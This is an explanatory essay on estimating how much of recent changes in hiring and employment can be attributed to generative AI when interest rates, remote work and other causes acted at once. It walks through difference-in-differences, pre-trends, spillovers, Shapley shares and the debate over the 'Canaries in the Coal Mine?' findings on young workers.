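# Attributing societal shifts to AI when many causes act at once

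## What it means to say that AI caused a change

Causal attribution means estimating how much of a change came from one cause when several acted at once. Epidemiologists do this for diseases, and economists do it for jobs and wages. Since late 2022, a new candidate cause has been generative AI, systems such as ChatGPT that write text and computer code on request. Hiring, elections, online media and science have all changed since these systems spread. Interest rates, remote work, the policies of large websites and the political climate have changed too, and it is hard to tell which change produced which.

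Companies might hire fewer programmers a year after they start to use AI that writes code. But if the central bank raised interest rates during the same year, loans would cost more, and companies that had been expanding on borrowed money might have stopped. A chart of programmer hiring would slope downwards whether the cause was AI, interest rates, or both.

Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, tracked 5,414 multinational firms that employ 38 percent of American programmers. During 2021, these firms' monthly hiring of technical staff rose from 2.5 to 3.0 percent of their technical workforce. It began to fall in March 2022, as the US Federal Reserve was starting a rapid series of interest rate rises. GitHub Copilot, the coding assistant they were studying, went on sale to companies ten months later, in January 2023. At firms that never bought Copilot during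 the study period, monthly hiring still dropped from 2.7 to 1.8 percent of technical staff between January 2022 and December 2024. Their own use of Copilot cannot explain that drop, though Copilot may still have affected hiring at the firms that did buy it.

### The terms

To say that AI caused a fall in hiring is to say that hiring would have been higher if the same firms had gone through the same years without AI. What would have happened without AI is called the *counterfactual*. Because nobody can observe it, any figure for "the effect of AI" is an observed number minus an estimated one, and most disputes in this field are about the estimate.

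A *confounder* is another cause that affects the outcome and is also correlated with where or when people use AI. Interest rates are an example because they affect hiring and rose at about the time AI spread. A review of labour research by the think tank Brookings lists others: over-hiring during the pandemic, suitability for remote work, exposure to tariffs and reliance on immigrant workers. Any of these might differ between occupations exposed to AI and those that are not.

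Researchers also need to know where AI is being used, and many rely on an *exposure score*, which rates how much of an occupation's work AI could do or is seen doing. The score does not show that a given employer uses AI. A tool can suit an occupation well before many of its workers adopt it. Brookings points out that several clerical occupations rank high on what AI could do for them and low on what people in them currently do with it. The scores also vary substantially with the AI model that produces them, according to IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026). Chandar (2025), in *AI and Labor Markets*, thinks the scores are better than their reputation, because one widely used set closely tracks what people do with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. But *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026) compared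 a corrected score with what workers reported in a 2024 survey and found a correlation of only 0.22.

*Adoption* means actual use of AI by a person, workplace or firm. Its definition is unsettled, though it sounds more precise than exposure. Chandar asks whether to count a single use or only daily use, one percent of staff or ten percent, and the free version or only the paid one. Estimates depend heavily on these choices. According to the San Francisco Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*, American worker surveys put use on the job at 35 to 40 percent while the main survey of firms put adoption at 5 to 7 percent, mostly because of differences in the survey questions.

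A second difficulty with adoption is that firms choose it. *Position* (2026), a paper on predicting AI's effects on work, notes that firms deploy AI where they expect the highest returns, and that labour shortages or rising wages can push a firm to invest in it. Changes in the labour market may therefore cause AI adoption as well as result from it. In Raymond and Dillon's data, the firms that later bought Copilot were already larger and hiring faster before Copilot existed.

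Last, a *spillover* is an effect of AI on the comparison group, the people or firms meant to show what would have happened without it.

### Difference-in-differences, and two ways to break it

The main method in this literature is difference-in-differences, in which the researcher subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in an affected group over the same period.

Suppose companies in some country hired 1,000 junior programmers in the year before coding AI arrived and 800 in the year after. They also hired trainee shop managers, who have no use for coding AI: 1,000 before and 900 after. If expensive credit and all other causes reduced hiring by 100 in each group, the companies would have hired 900 programmers without AI. The estimated effect of AI is the change in programmer hiring minus the change in shop-manager hiring, or −200 − (−100) = −100 hires. AI's *attributable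 share*, the part of a change that would not have happened without it, is therefore half of the fall in programmer hiring.

Everything hangs on that "if". Its name is *parallel trends*: the assumption that both groups would have changed alike without AI. *A primer on optimal transport for causal inference with observational data* (2025) explains the demand it makes, which is that the comparison group's change must capture every influence on the outcome over time except the treatment itself. In symbols, write Y⁰ for hires in a world without AI, with a subscript 0 for the year before and 1 for the year after, and let A = 1 mark the programmers and A = 0 the shop managers. Parallel trends holds when

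E(Y₁⁰ − Y₀⁰ | A = 1) = E(Y₁⁰ − Y₀⁰ | A = 0),

where E stands for the average. Provided also that nobody changed their hiring early in expectation of AI, the average effect on the programmers is then the observed change for A = 1 minus the observed change for A = 0, as *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025) sets out. The trouble sits in the term Y₁⁰ for A = 1, the programmers' hires after AI's arrival but without AI. No data contain it, and for that reason *Confounding and Regression Adjustment in Difference-in-Differences* (2019) calls the assumption untestable.

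The estimate also depends on the unit in which the trends are assumed to be parallel. Suppose the number of shop managers had gone from 500 to 400. That is still a loss of 100 people, so AI's estimated effect is still −100. But both groups shrank by 20 percent, so the estimated effect in percentage terms is zero. A researcher has to justify the choice of unit with something other than the arithmetic.

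Now look further back in the same invented country.

| Hires | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 (after AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior programmers | 1,200 | 1,100 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Trainee shop managers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 |

Programmer hiring was already falling by 100 a year before AI arrived, while shop-manager hiring held steady. This earlier divergence between the groups is called a *pre-trend*. If the decline had continued, programmer hiring in Year 4 would have fallen by 100 from that trend and by another 100 from whatever also reduced shop-manager hiring. Employers would then have hired 800 programmers without any AI, so the estimated effect goes from −100 to zero.

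Hiring surges during the pandemic can distort estimates of AI's effect on employment. *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* ran a difference-in-differences on American occupations from 2015 to 2024, with 2022 as the dividing line. Employment in highly exposed occupations had jumped in 2020 and 2021, when professional work went remote. The coefficient linking exposure to employment was 0.94 and 0.56 in those years, against an average of −0.35 before. With the two pandemic years included, the estimate suggested that AI had reduced employment. Without them, it was 0.042 with a standard error of 0.114, which is indistinguishable from zero. Raymond and Dillon made a simple comparison in their own data between Copilot's eventual buyers and other firms, before and after November 2022. The buyers' technical hiring fell by 10.1 percent relative to the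 other firms, while their technical headcount rose by 6.7 percent. The first figure could be read as AI destroying jobs and the second as AI creating them, but both mostly trace back to a burst of hiring by the buyers in 2021.

Researchers routinely check for pre-trends, but finding none is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a small or noisy study can miss a sizeable pre-trend, just as it can miss a sizeable effect. (The smallest true effect that a study would detect with a stated probability, usually 80 percent, is its minimum detectable effect.) *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a guide to the method, therefore recommends reporting how large a pre-trend the test could have detected and how the result changes if parallel trends fails by various amounts. This gives a range of possible effects instead of a single number. In the invented country, suppose the old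 slide would have continued at a rate somewhere between 50 and 150 a year. AI's effect then lies between −50 and +50. *Synthetic Parallel Trends* (2025) similarly interprets its own weaker assumption as a limit on how far the divergence after the event may depart from the divergence before it.

The method also gives the wrong answer if AI affects the hiring of shop managers. In the two-year figures, ignoring the pre-trend, shop-manager hiring fell by 100. If retail chains used the money they saved on programmers to open new shops, and so hired 60 trainee managers they would not otherwise have hired, then shop-manager hiring would have fallen by 160 without AI. Assuming programmer hiring would also have fallen by 160 without AI, AI caused 40 of the 200 lost programmer hires, but the method still gives an estimate of 100.

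The other 60 comes from the effect on shop managers. Each group's change is a common part δ plus that group's own effect τ. Subtracting one change from the other cancels δ and leaves τ for programmers minus τ for shop managers, here −40 − 60 = −100. As *Heterogeneous Policy Effects in Comparative Case Studies with Treated-Unit Microdata* (2026) points out, comparing two affected groups gives the difference between the two effects and neither effect alone. More data of the same kind would not separate them.

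### Other ways to estimate the missing world

An *event study* compares the groups separately for each month or year before and after an event, and plots the gap between them over time. Researchers hope to see a flat line before the event and a bend after it. The design still depends on parallel trends and on people not having acted in advance. When Raymond and Dillon centred such a plot on the month each firm bought Copilot, the line for hiring was already sloping down before the purchase.

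A *synthetic control* helps when no single comparison group closely resembles the affected one. The researcher combines several unaffected units, perhaps 60 percent of one country and 40 percent of another, so that the mixture closely tracks the affected unit before the event. The researcher then assumes that the mixture would have kept tracking the affected unit without the event, and that the event didn't affect any unit in the mixture. The choice and weighting of units can overturn a result. Albrecht (2025), in *The Invisible Hand Screws Up Your Regression*, describes a study of airline mergers in which an ordinary comparison of routes suggested that mergers cut fares by 4 to 8 percent. The estimated cut disappeared when the comparison routes were reweighted to match the earlier trends. But reweighting didn't correct for spillovers, and because airlines set prices across whole networks,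 a merger could also change fares on the comparison routes.

An *instrumental variable* makes some firms more likely to adopt AI and affects the outcome only through that adoption. Raymond and Dillon used the timing of GitHub's sales meetings. Firms that already kept their code on GitHub met its sales staff for contract reviews, on dates fixed before Copilot existed. Buying Copilot at a review was easier than making a separate purchase with its own legal and security checks, so some firms got it sooner because of their review dates, which plausibly had nothing to do with their hiring plans. A year after a review, firms were about 19 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting for a review, and their technical hiring was 7.6 percent lower. Since the reviews changed the behaviour of only about a fifth of firms, the effect on those firms must be much larger than 7.6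 percent. Raymond and Dillon estimate that Copilot cut their quarterly technical hiring by 29 percent, with no rise in departures.

The assumptions are that reviews affect hiring only through Copilot, that no firm adopts later because of a review, and that firms with early and late dates were on the same hiring trend. Two checks support the design. Reviews held before Copilot's launch had no effect on technical hiring, and reviews held after it had no effect on hiring for jobs such as accounting. Firms with early dates were somewhat larger, but controlling for size did not change the results. Dillon works at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, although the finding does little to promote Copilot. The 29 percent applies to firms that bought Copilot because of a review, and may not apply to firms that would have bought it anyway. Good instruments are rare, and *A primer on optimal transport* adds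 that their validity is difficult to test.

A *natural experiment* is an event outside researchers' control, such as a ban or an outage, that changes access to AI for some people and not others. The GitHub calendar is a less dramatic example. The researcher assumes that the trend under study did not cause the event, and that nothing else relevant changed for the same people on the same day. The event also has to change what people do, and blocking a website may not do that if people can easily reach it another way.

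In a *randomised experiment*, the researcher assigns access to AI by lottery. Confounders, known and unknown, such as interest rates and ambitious managers, then affect both groups alike, apart from chance differences. This works well for individual workers and individual tasks. Raymond and Dillon consider it generally infeasible across firms, though Chandar suggests that an AI company could offer discounted subscriptions to randomly chosen firms and follow them for months or years. That design would still assume that the discounted firms do not affect the others. If they used AI to take customers from firms in the comparison group, the result would be misleading even though the lottery was fair.

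### Why shares of blame need not add up to 100 percent

Suppose a study has measured the effects on one company exactly. AI alone would have eliminated 4 jobs, and high interest rates alone would have eliminated 6. Together they eliminated 15 rather than 10, because high rates forced the company to look for savings and AI gave it a way to make them.

The company lost 15 jobs with both AI and high rates present. Without AI it would have lost 6, so removing AI saves 9 jobs, and AI's attributable share is 60%. Without high rates it would have lost 4, so removing them saves 11, and their attributable share is 73%. The jobs saved add up to 20, more than the 15 lost, because five of the jobs were lost only when both causes were present. Removing either cause saves those five, so they count toward both shares.

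Attributable shares can also add up to less than the total change. If AI alone would have eliminated 10 jobs at a company, high interest rates alone would have eliminated 10, and both together eliminated the same 10, then removing either cause would have saved no jobs. Each cause therefore has an attributable share of zero, even though the company lost 10 jobs.

Epidemiologists have long dealt with this problem. Their version of the attributable share is the population-attributable fraction, the proportion of a disease that would disappear if one risk factor were removed. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* cites worldwide figures that attribute 39.1 percent of deaths from oesophageal cancer to smoking, 31.8 percent to alcohol, 19.0 percent to a diet low in fruit, 18.6 percent to high body mass and 7.3 percent to chewing tobacco. These sum to 115.8 percent, even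 before any other cause is counted. For ischaemic heart disease, according to *Estimating risk factor attributable burden*, the sum is almost 270 percent. The sums can exceed 100 percent because a heart attack that took smoking, inactivity and a poor diet together is counted under all three. *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost* notes that this is useful, because a harm with several causes can be prevented in several ways. Likewise, a government could save most of the 15 jobs lost at the company by acting on either cause. But a headline such as "AI responsible for 60 percent of job losses" leads readers to suppose that everything else was responsible for the other 40 percent.

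People who want shares that add up can introduce the causes one at a time and credit each with what it adds. If AI comes first, it gets 4 and high rates get the remaining 11. If high rates come first, they get 6 and AI gets 9. Both orders account for all 15 jobs, but AI's share is more than twice as large when it comes second. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), which deals with banks' financial forecasts, traces this discrepancy to the interaction between the causes, which is counted toward whichever one comes later.

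Averaging over all the possible orders gives the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a group of cooperating players. In the example, AI gets (4 + 9) / 2 = 6.5 jobs and high rates get (6 + 11) / 2 = 8.5, which sum to 15. *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) lists the conditions that only this rule satisfies: the shares sum to the total; two causes that always contribute the same amount get the same share; a cause that never adds anything gets nothing; and when two outcomes are added together, each cause's share of the sum is the sum of its shares of the two outcomes. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026) proves that a rule climate scientists had independently proposed for splitting a simulated change among interacting factors is the Shapley value.

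The rule still involves some arbitrary choices. It splits the five joint jobs evenly, two and a half each, which is a convention about fairness that no measurement could show to be right or wrong. The result also depends on how the analyst lists the causes. Suppose high rates do damage only when loans are expensive and investors are nervous, and the analyst enters these as two causes instead of one. AI's Shapley share then drops from 6.5 jobs to about 5.7, even though nothing about the company has changed. The share drops because AI now comes before the damage from high rates is complete in more of the possible orders.

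The rule also needs the outcome for every combination of causes, and ten causes have 1,024 combinations. Climate modellers and bank forecasters can rerun their models with one factor switched off, but nobody can rerun the labour market of 2022 to 2026. The 4 and the 6 would therefore have to be estimated with designs like those above, and would depend on the same assumptions.

### A gap between groups and the effect on everyone

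In one version of the example of programmers and shop managers, AI reduced programming hires by 40 and increased shop hires by 60. The measured gap was −100, but AI raised total hiring across the two groups by 20.

The same gap also fits the opposite story. Suppose that programmers without work stop spending, so shops hire 60 fewer trainee managers because of AI. Other causes then explain only 40 of the fall of 100 in shop manager hires. Programmers would also have lost 40 hires without AI, so AI reduced their hiring by 160, and hiring across both groups by 220. The data are the same in both stories, with programmer hires falling from 1,000 to 800 and shop manager hires from 1,000 to 900. A *relative effect* is the gap that AI opens between groups, and an *aggregate effect* is what AI does to the whole society. The relative effect alone does not determine the aggregate effect. In US payroll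 records, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) finds young workers in AI-exposed jobs 19 percent behind their less exposed peers, but no economy-wide job loss, and it calls these findings descriptive, not causal.

Albrecht gives the example of a concert, where someone who stands up sees better than the person behind. Comparing the two suggests that standing improves the view, but if everyone stands, nobody sees better and everyone gets tired. *A Market Interpretation of Treatment Effects* (Minton and Mulligan, 2024) argues that markets usually behave this way, because prices and wages carry an effect on some firms over to the rest. If one firm writes software more cheaply with AI, it gains on its rivals. When all of them do, the price of software falls and the gain may go to their customers. Studying a small group of early adopters gives a cleaner estimate of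 what happened to those few, since they can hardly move a whole market. But it is a worse guide to what happens when everyone adopts, because so much of the market has yet to adjust.

A comparison across regions or occupations estimates a slope, which is how much worse things went where exposure was higher. It leaves out any effect common to all of them, such as that of a central bank cutting rates because unemployment had risen. Macroeconomists call this the "missing intercept". In the invented example, it would be part of δ. *Estimating the Missing Intercept* (Matthes, Nagasaka and Schwartzman, 2025) describes the same problem for government spending and stock-market wealth.

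Estimates of how Chinese imports affected American jobs show how much can depend on the effect that regional comparisons leave out. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that regions competing heavily with Chinese goods lost jobs relative to regions that did not. Multiplying the estimated job loss per unit of import exposure by the national rise in imports gives about 1.5 million lost manufacturing jobs. They offered this figure as a benchmark, and Albrecht traces it through years of trade debates. Benjamin Moll warns in his slides *The Missing Intercept Problem* that such scaling works only under strong assumptions. Later researchers used full models of the economy to estimate the effect shared by all regions. One team estimated that 2.2 million jobs were lost, while another estimated that about 1.5 million were gained. The teams agreed on the regional comparison, but their models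 differed on how the rest of the economy responded.

Raymond and Dillon give the same warning about their own result. A junior programmer whom a Copilot-using firm does not hire may find work at a smaller company or in another technical job, which would make the national loss smaller than the firms' figures imply. Or the adopting firms may take business from competitors, who then cut staff, which would make the national loss larger. Estimating the total from the gap requires either an economic model or a comparison with a place that AI has not reached. *Heterogeneous Policy Effects* makes such a comparison for policies that one jurisdiction adopts and others do not. Comparing the adopting jurisdiction with others gives the average effect, comparing the groups within it gives the gap, and the two together determine each group's effect. With the invented figures, if the average is +10 hires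 per group and the gap is −100, the two effects must be −40 and +60. This method is hard to apply to AI because the same tools are now on sale almost everywhere, so it is difficult to find a jurisdiction without them.

### "What did AI do?" and "What caused this decline?"

John Stuart Mill observed in 1843 that it is usually much easier to study the effects of causes than the causes of effects. Everything above concerned the effects of a cause, namely what changes when AI is present. *Causality and Statistical Learning* (2010) calls this forward causal inference and considers it more doable, while granting that the reverse question, why something happened, is often more interesting and motivates much of social science. In practice, researchers usually break a "why" question into several forward questions and see how much of the outcome the answers explain together.

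Explaining the decline in programmer hiring requires estimating the effects of AI, interest rates, the correction after pandemic hiring, and any other causes, including ones nobody thought to measure. Because these causes interact, their separate effects add up to more or less than the whole decline. Raymond and Dillon estimate Copilot's effect with some precision. On what caused the decline, they offer a bound, finding that contractions specific to technical occupations account for at least half of the drop in technical hiring after 2022. Copilot does not account for all of the rest.

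The reverse question is hard even with one cause and perfect data. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (Dawid, Musio and Fienberg, 2013) gives the example of Ann, who has a headache. A large, well-run trial has found that 30 percent of people lose their headache within half an hour if they take aspirin, and 12 percent if they do not. Ann should take one, since it raises her chances from 12 to 30 percent. But if she takes it and her headache goes, the trial doesn't establish whether the aspirin cured her. Of a hundred people like her who take aspirin, 30 recover. If those 30 include all 12 who would have recovered anyway, the aspirin cured the other 18, and the probability that it cured Ann is 18 in 30, or 60 percent. But aspirin might also prolong some headaches that would have gone by themselves. Some or all of the 12 would then be outside the 30, and the probability could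 be as high as 100 percent. The trial cannot narrow this range, because nobody can be observed both with and without aspirin for the same headache.

A programmer whom a company turned down is in Ann's position. An estimate that Copilot cut hiring by 29 percent at a certain kind of firm does not show whether Copilot caused this rejection. Asking the company is not a reliable way to find out. Brookings warns against research that relies on firms' own statements, because an executive can attribute a hiring freeze to AI with some pride but would find it harder to admit having hired too many people after the pandemic.

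Saying that AI caused a change means comparing the actual world with one without AI, and statistical methods can't settle which comparison to use. When American states and other governments sued tobacco companies over the cost of treating smokers, the companies could have argued that smokers die younger and so save health services money. Dawid and colleagues recount that courts have usually ruled this defence out. As a matter of policy, the relevant comparison was a world in which people lived just as long but in better health. Similarly, "without AI" could mean that nobody ever released ChatGPT, that companies adopted AI more slowly, or that a single firm went without it while its competitors carried on. Hiring would differ between these worlds, and interest rates might too, because central banks respond to unemployment. Raymond and Dillon's 29 percent figure uses the single-firm comparison.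 It compares a firm that has Copilot with the same firm still waiting to buy it, and assumes that nothing changes for everybody else.

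## Young workers in AI-exposed jobs in the United States

Few researchers have anything like GitHub's sales calendar. Most instead compare occupations to see whether jobs with many tasks that AI can do have shrunk relative to jobs with few. The most prominent American study of this kind is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues first released in August 2025 and revised a year later with data through June 2026.

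### The payroll records and the six facts

The data come from ADP, which runs payroll for firms employing more than 26 million Americans. Brynjolfsson and colleagues kept only the firms with records in every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and counted their full-time staff under 70, between 3.5 and 5 million people a month. Fixing the set of firms keeps companies that join or leave ADP from being counted as hiring or firing, but it also excludes firms that closed during that period. Employment in the panel grew by 6.3 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, about twice the national rate of 3.1 percent. The panel overrepresents large firms and manufacturers and underrepresents shops and restaurants.

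The researchers gave each occupation an exposure score that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. Eloundou's team used GPT-4 to rate the tasks that a US government catalogue lists for each occupation, with human ratings as a check. A task counts in full if the model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and counts half if that would need extra software. An occupation with ten tasks would score about 0.5 if the model alone could halve the time for four of them and could do so for two more with extra software. The researchers then sorted occupations by score into five groups, or quintiles. Cleaners and forklift operators are in the least exposed quintile, registered nurses and truck drivers in the middle one, and software developers in the most exposed.

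They report six facts:

1. There is no sign of economy-wide job loss. Employment in the most exposed quintile grew by about 4 percent, against 6 percent for the whole panel.
2. Workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations have fallen 19 percent behind their peers in less exposed ones. Older workers show no comparable gap.
3. The gap among the young has widened steadily since the first release.
4. It comes from hiring. The rate at which young workers left or lost jobs went down, and went down at least as much in exposed occupations as elsewhere, but firms took on fewer new ones.
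5. The losses are in occupations where people hand tasks over to AI. Where they mostly use it as a helper, employment is flat or rising.
6. Base pay has barely diverged. The records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in the highly paid exposed jobs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues regard the difference between automating and complementary uses of AI as their most direct evidence on how it affects employment. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, publishes statistics on the tasks people bring to it and classes conversations as automating, such as telling Claude to write a report, or complementary, such as asking it to check a draft. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 10 percent more in occupations where automating use was one standard deviation higher, and this link weakened steadily with age. Complementary use was not linked to a fall in employment among young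 workers and had a slightly positive link with employment among workers over 40.

There is no obvious reason why a rise in interest rates would sort jobs in this way. But the classification is based on one company's users, and the result has not been clearly replicated in other data. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, looked for the same contrast in the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey used to calculate the official unemployment rate. Their estimate was in the same direction, but the interval around it included zero, and the result depended on how they treated earlier trends.

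### Where the 19 percent comes from

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two quintiles of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the two most exposed quintiles was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other three (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

Nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the jobs least exposed to AI, which raises the problem of spillovers. For every 100 young workers in the panel in November 2022, about 57 were in the two most exposed quintiles and 43 were in other jobs. By June 2026 those numbers were about 51 and 47, a total of 98.

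If five of the 47 would have had exposed jobs in a world without AI, that world would have had 56 young people in exposed jobs and 42 in others. Both groups would have shrunk by about 2 percent since 2022, with no gap between them. In this invented case, AI opened a 19 percent gap by shifting five young workers in a hundred into different jobs, without leaving any of them unemployed. Each person who moves counts twice, once as a loss to the exposed group and once as a gain to the comparison group.

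Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked whether workers had begun to switch between exposure groups more often and found no meaningful change. That check covers people who change occupation, so it would miss a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but took a first job in a warehouse. It also does not show how many of the missing workers found jobs at firms outside the panel, which the researchers name as a particular concern.

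### Why the headline rose from 13 to 19 percent

Brynjolfsson and colleagues first estimated a 13 percent relative decline in employment for young workers in AI-exposed jobs, using data to July 2025. They raised the estimate to 16 percent in November 2025. Both figures came from a regression that compares young workers in more and less exposed occupations within the same firm and month. This comparison removes the effect of a firm-wide hiring freeze caused by, for example, more expensive loans.

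The August 2026 figure of 19 percent is a simple ratio, with nothing held constant. The gap in the July 2025 data was 15 percent by the same ratio, so the comparable change over eleven months is from 15 to 19 percent, not from 13 to 19.

Meanwhile, the within-firm estimate became less stable. For the revision, the researchers improved how they match job titles to exposure scores and, where they could, filled in missing occupations from workers' own records (about 30 percent of workers had no job title). They then reran the original within-firm regression on data through June 2026, using the original rules for which firms to include. The estimate for the most exposed quintile shrank by more than half, to about 5 percent, and is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimate for the second most exposed quintile held up, at about 12 percent. Under looser inclusion rules, both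 estimates are statistically significant, at about 7 percent for the most exposed quintile and 11 percent for the second.

The researchers say they now prefer the ratio because it requires no modelling choices. It is easier to check, but without controls it also reflects every firm-level cause that the regression was meant to remove. The larger headline figure is therefore weaker evidence about AI than the smaller ones were.

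In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) call their results descriptive patterns and write that they cannot yet answer definitively whether AI is the cause. They are cautious because the employment gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI, and the gap is bigger in the ADP panel than in national surveys.

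Between 2022 and 2024, the youngest workers in the most exposed quintile fell 13.2 percentage points behind those in the least exposed quintile in the ADP panel, but only 2.2 points behind in the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau household survey. The survey's interval runs from 5.5 points behind to 1.1 ahead. The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial firms, at 23.1 and 21.3 points. In education, health and public administration, however, exposed young workers were 24.5 points ahead in the survey and 7.4 behind in ADP. The Census Bureau changed its population weights for 2024, which explains some of the difference between the sources. Without weights, the survey's overall gap rises to 4.7 points, still far below ADP's.

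### Interest rates

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested rival causes with a regression on the growth of each occupation's young workforce from November 2022 to June 2026, using firms with records back to 2018. They compared the most exposed quintile with the least exposed, then controlled for one rival cause at a time.

| What the regression holds constant | Gap for ages 22–25, in percentage points | Standard error |
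|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Share of job postings offering remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Whether the job can be done from home | −17.3 | 4.0 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| Interest rates, remote postings and degrees together | −8.0 | 5.7 |

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue that rising interest rates contributed to the decline in young workers' employment. Both are economists at Google, which has a stake in the answer. Almost half of the decline among software engineers and customer service workers, the two occupations the original study highlighted, had happened by June 2023. For AI to have caused that early decline, companies would have had to decide within about six months that a chatbot could replace junior staff, then rebuild their systems around it. OpenAI did not sell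 programmers access to ChatGPT's model until March 2023 or release a business version until that August. Job postings for the most exposed quintile had peaked in March and April 2022, as the Federal Reserve began raising rates. About 38 percent of workers in that quintile are in information, finance, and professional and technical services, compared with less than 2 percent in the least exposed quintile. The two economists consider those industries especially sensitive to the cost of capital.

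They also point out that a hiring freeze that treats every age alike looks, in payroll data, as if it fell only on the young. If an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 hires and dismisses nobody for a year, the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter, because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive. The group aged 26 to 30 stays the same size, because it loses its 30-year-olds but gains the former 25-year-olds. In the job postings, junior and senior roles in exposed occupations did fall roughly in parallel.

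Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied in February in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, using existing estimates of how strongly employment in each occupation had responded to past rate changes. Construction jobs respond strongly and have little to do with AI, and across all occupations, the more exposed ones were slightly less sensitive to rates. When they split occupations into a more and a less rate-sensitive half, young workers in the most exposed jobs did worse than average in both. In the August regression, holding rate sensitivity constant changes the gap by a tenth of a point.

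The control for interest-rate sensitivity is a weaker test than it looks. The sensitivity estimates, by Gregor Zens and two colleagues, are not specific to young workers and rest on rate changes before 2020, which acted mostly through goods-producing industries. The 2022 rises may have affected software and finance in a way the earlier ones did not. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite the same work by Zens for the opposite point, that rate rises are harder on people whose tasks are easy to automate. The control shows that the old pattern of rate sensitivity cannot explain the gap, but it is weaker evidence about the effects of the 2022 rises.

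In response to the point about age groups, Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that a similar gap appears among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that do not require a degree. Hiring rates in these two groups should differ less between exposed and other jobs, because workers do not have to finish college before entering the exposed ones. They add that firms cut hiring of exposed young workers by more than ageing alone would explain, and that the gap kept widening to mid-2026, long after rates had peaked.

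But in the February note, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also conceded much of the Google economists' point about timing. When they controlled for overall changes at each firm, the decline for exposed young workers became significant only in 2024, and they attributed the earlier decline at least partly to something other than AI. The remaining dispute is about the years after 2023, when companies had had time to act and interest rates had stopped rising.

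### Remote work

Unemployment among recent graduates aged 22 to 27 was 5.6 percent in March 2026, up from 3.6 percent seven years earlier, according to the New York Fed (2026). Emanuel, an economist there, thinks most of this kind of rise has little to do with AI. *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2026) argues that managers find it harder to train beginners remotely, and so prefer to hire people who already know the job.

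The three researchers compared occupations that people can do remotely, such as software engineering, with occupations that they cannot, such as mechanical engineering. In the remote-friendly occupations, unemployment rose by almost a percentage point among young graduates between 2017–19 and 2022–24, while it fell slightly among older workers. In the other occupations, the unemployment gap between young and older workers widened in 2020 but soon closed. From these differences, the researchers made what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation that remote work can explain 64 percent of the rise in young graduates' unemployment over the period.

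Records from one Fortune 500 company support the idea that remote work reduces the hiring of beginners. The company hired fewer beginners while its offices were closed and resumed hiring them when the offices reopened, except on teams spread over several locations, where it kept choosing experienced people. A general slump in demand for software would not obviously affect those two kinds of team differently. However, the records cover only one company, and remote-friendly jobs are often exposed to AI too. Emanuel and her co-authors report that the difference between remote-friendly and other occupations remains when they hold AI exposure constant.

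In the ADP panel, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the AI gap remains when they hold remote work constant, though it shrinks from 17.9 points to 15.2 or 17.3, depending on the measure. The gap also appears in occupations that score high on AI exposure but that people can hardly do from home, such as bank tellers, receptionists and file clerks.

Lambert and Schindler used job postings and online career profiles, and found that AI exposure no longer predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran nearly the same regression on ADP's records and found the opposite. When they included both AI exposure and remote work, an occupation one standard deviation more exposed to AI had a junior share 1.5 percentage points lower in 2025, relative to 2019, while remote work had no negative effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute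 the difference to the data, and note that the two teams also defined "junior" differently, one by age and the other by seniority of role.

The same equation gives opposite answers in two large datasets, so neither answer deserves much confidence. The ADP version is also flawed because its AI estimate was already −0.64 points in 2022, a year that was nearly over when ChatGPT came out, and −0.59 in 2018. Much of the movement may come from 2019 being an unusual baseline year.

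The 64 percent claim is about unemployment since before the pandemic, while the 19 percent claim is about headcount since November 2022. Remote work could account for most of the change in unemployment but little of the change in headcount.

### Education

Education is the only control that greatly reduces the estimated gap. Holding constant the share of workers with a degree about halves it, from 17.9 to 9.1 points. In the larger panel of firms with records since 2021, the same control reduces the gap from 19.3 to 5.9 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

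Two explanations fit this. The first is that graduates had trouble for reasons unrelated to AI. Those who left college after 2020 had spent part of their education in lockdown, and employers may have found them less well prepared. Because graduates cluster in exposed occupations, the regression without a control would wrongly attribute their troubles to AI, and the 9.1 estimate would be closer to the truth.

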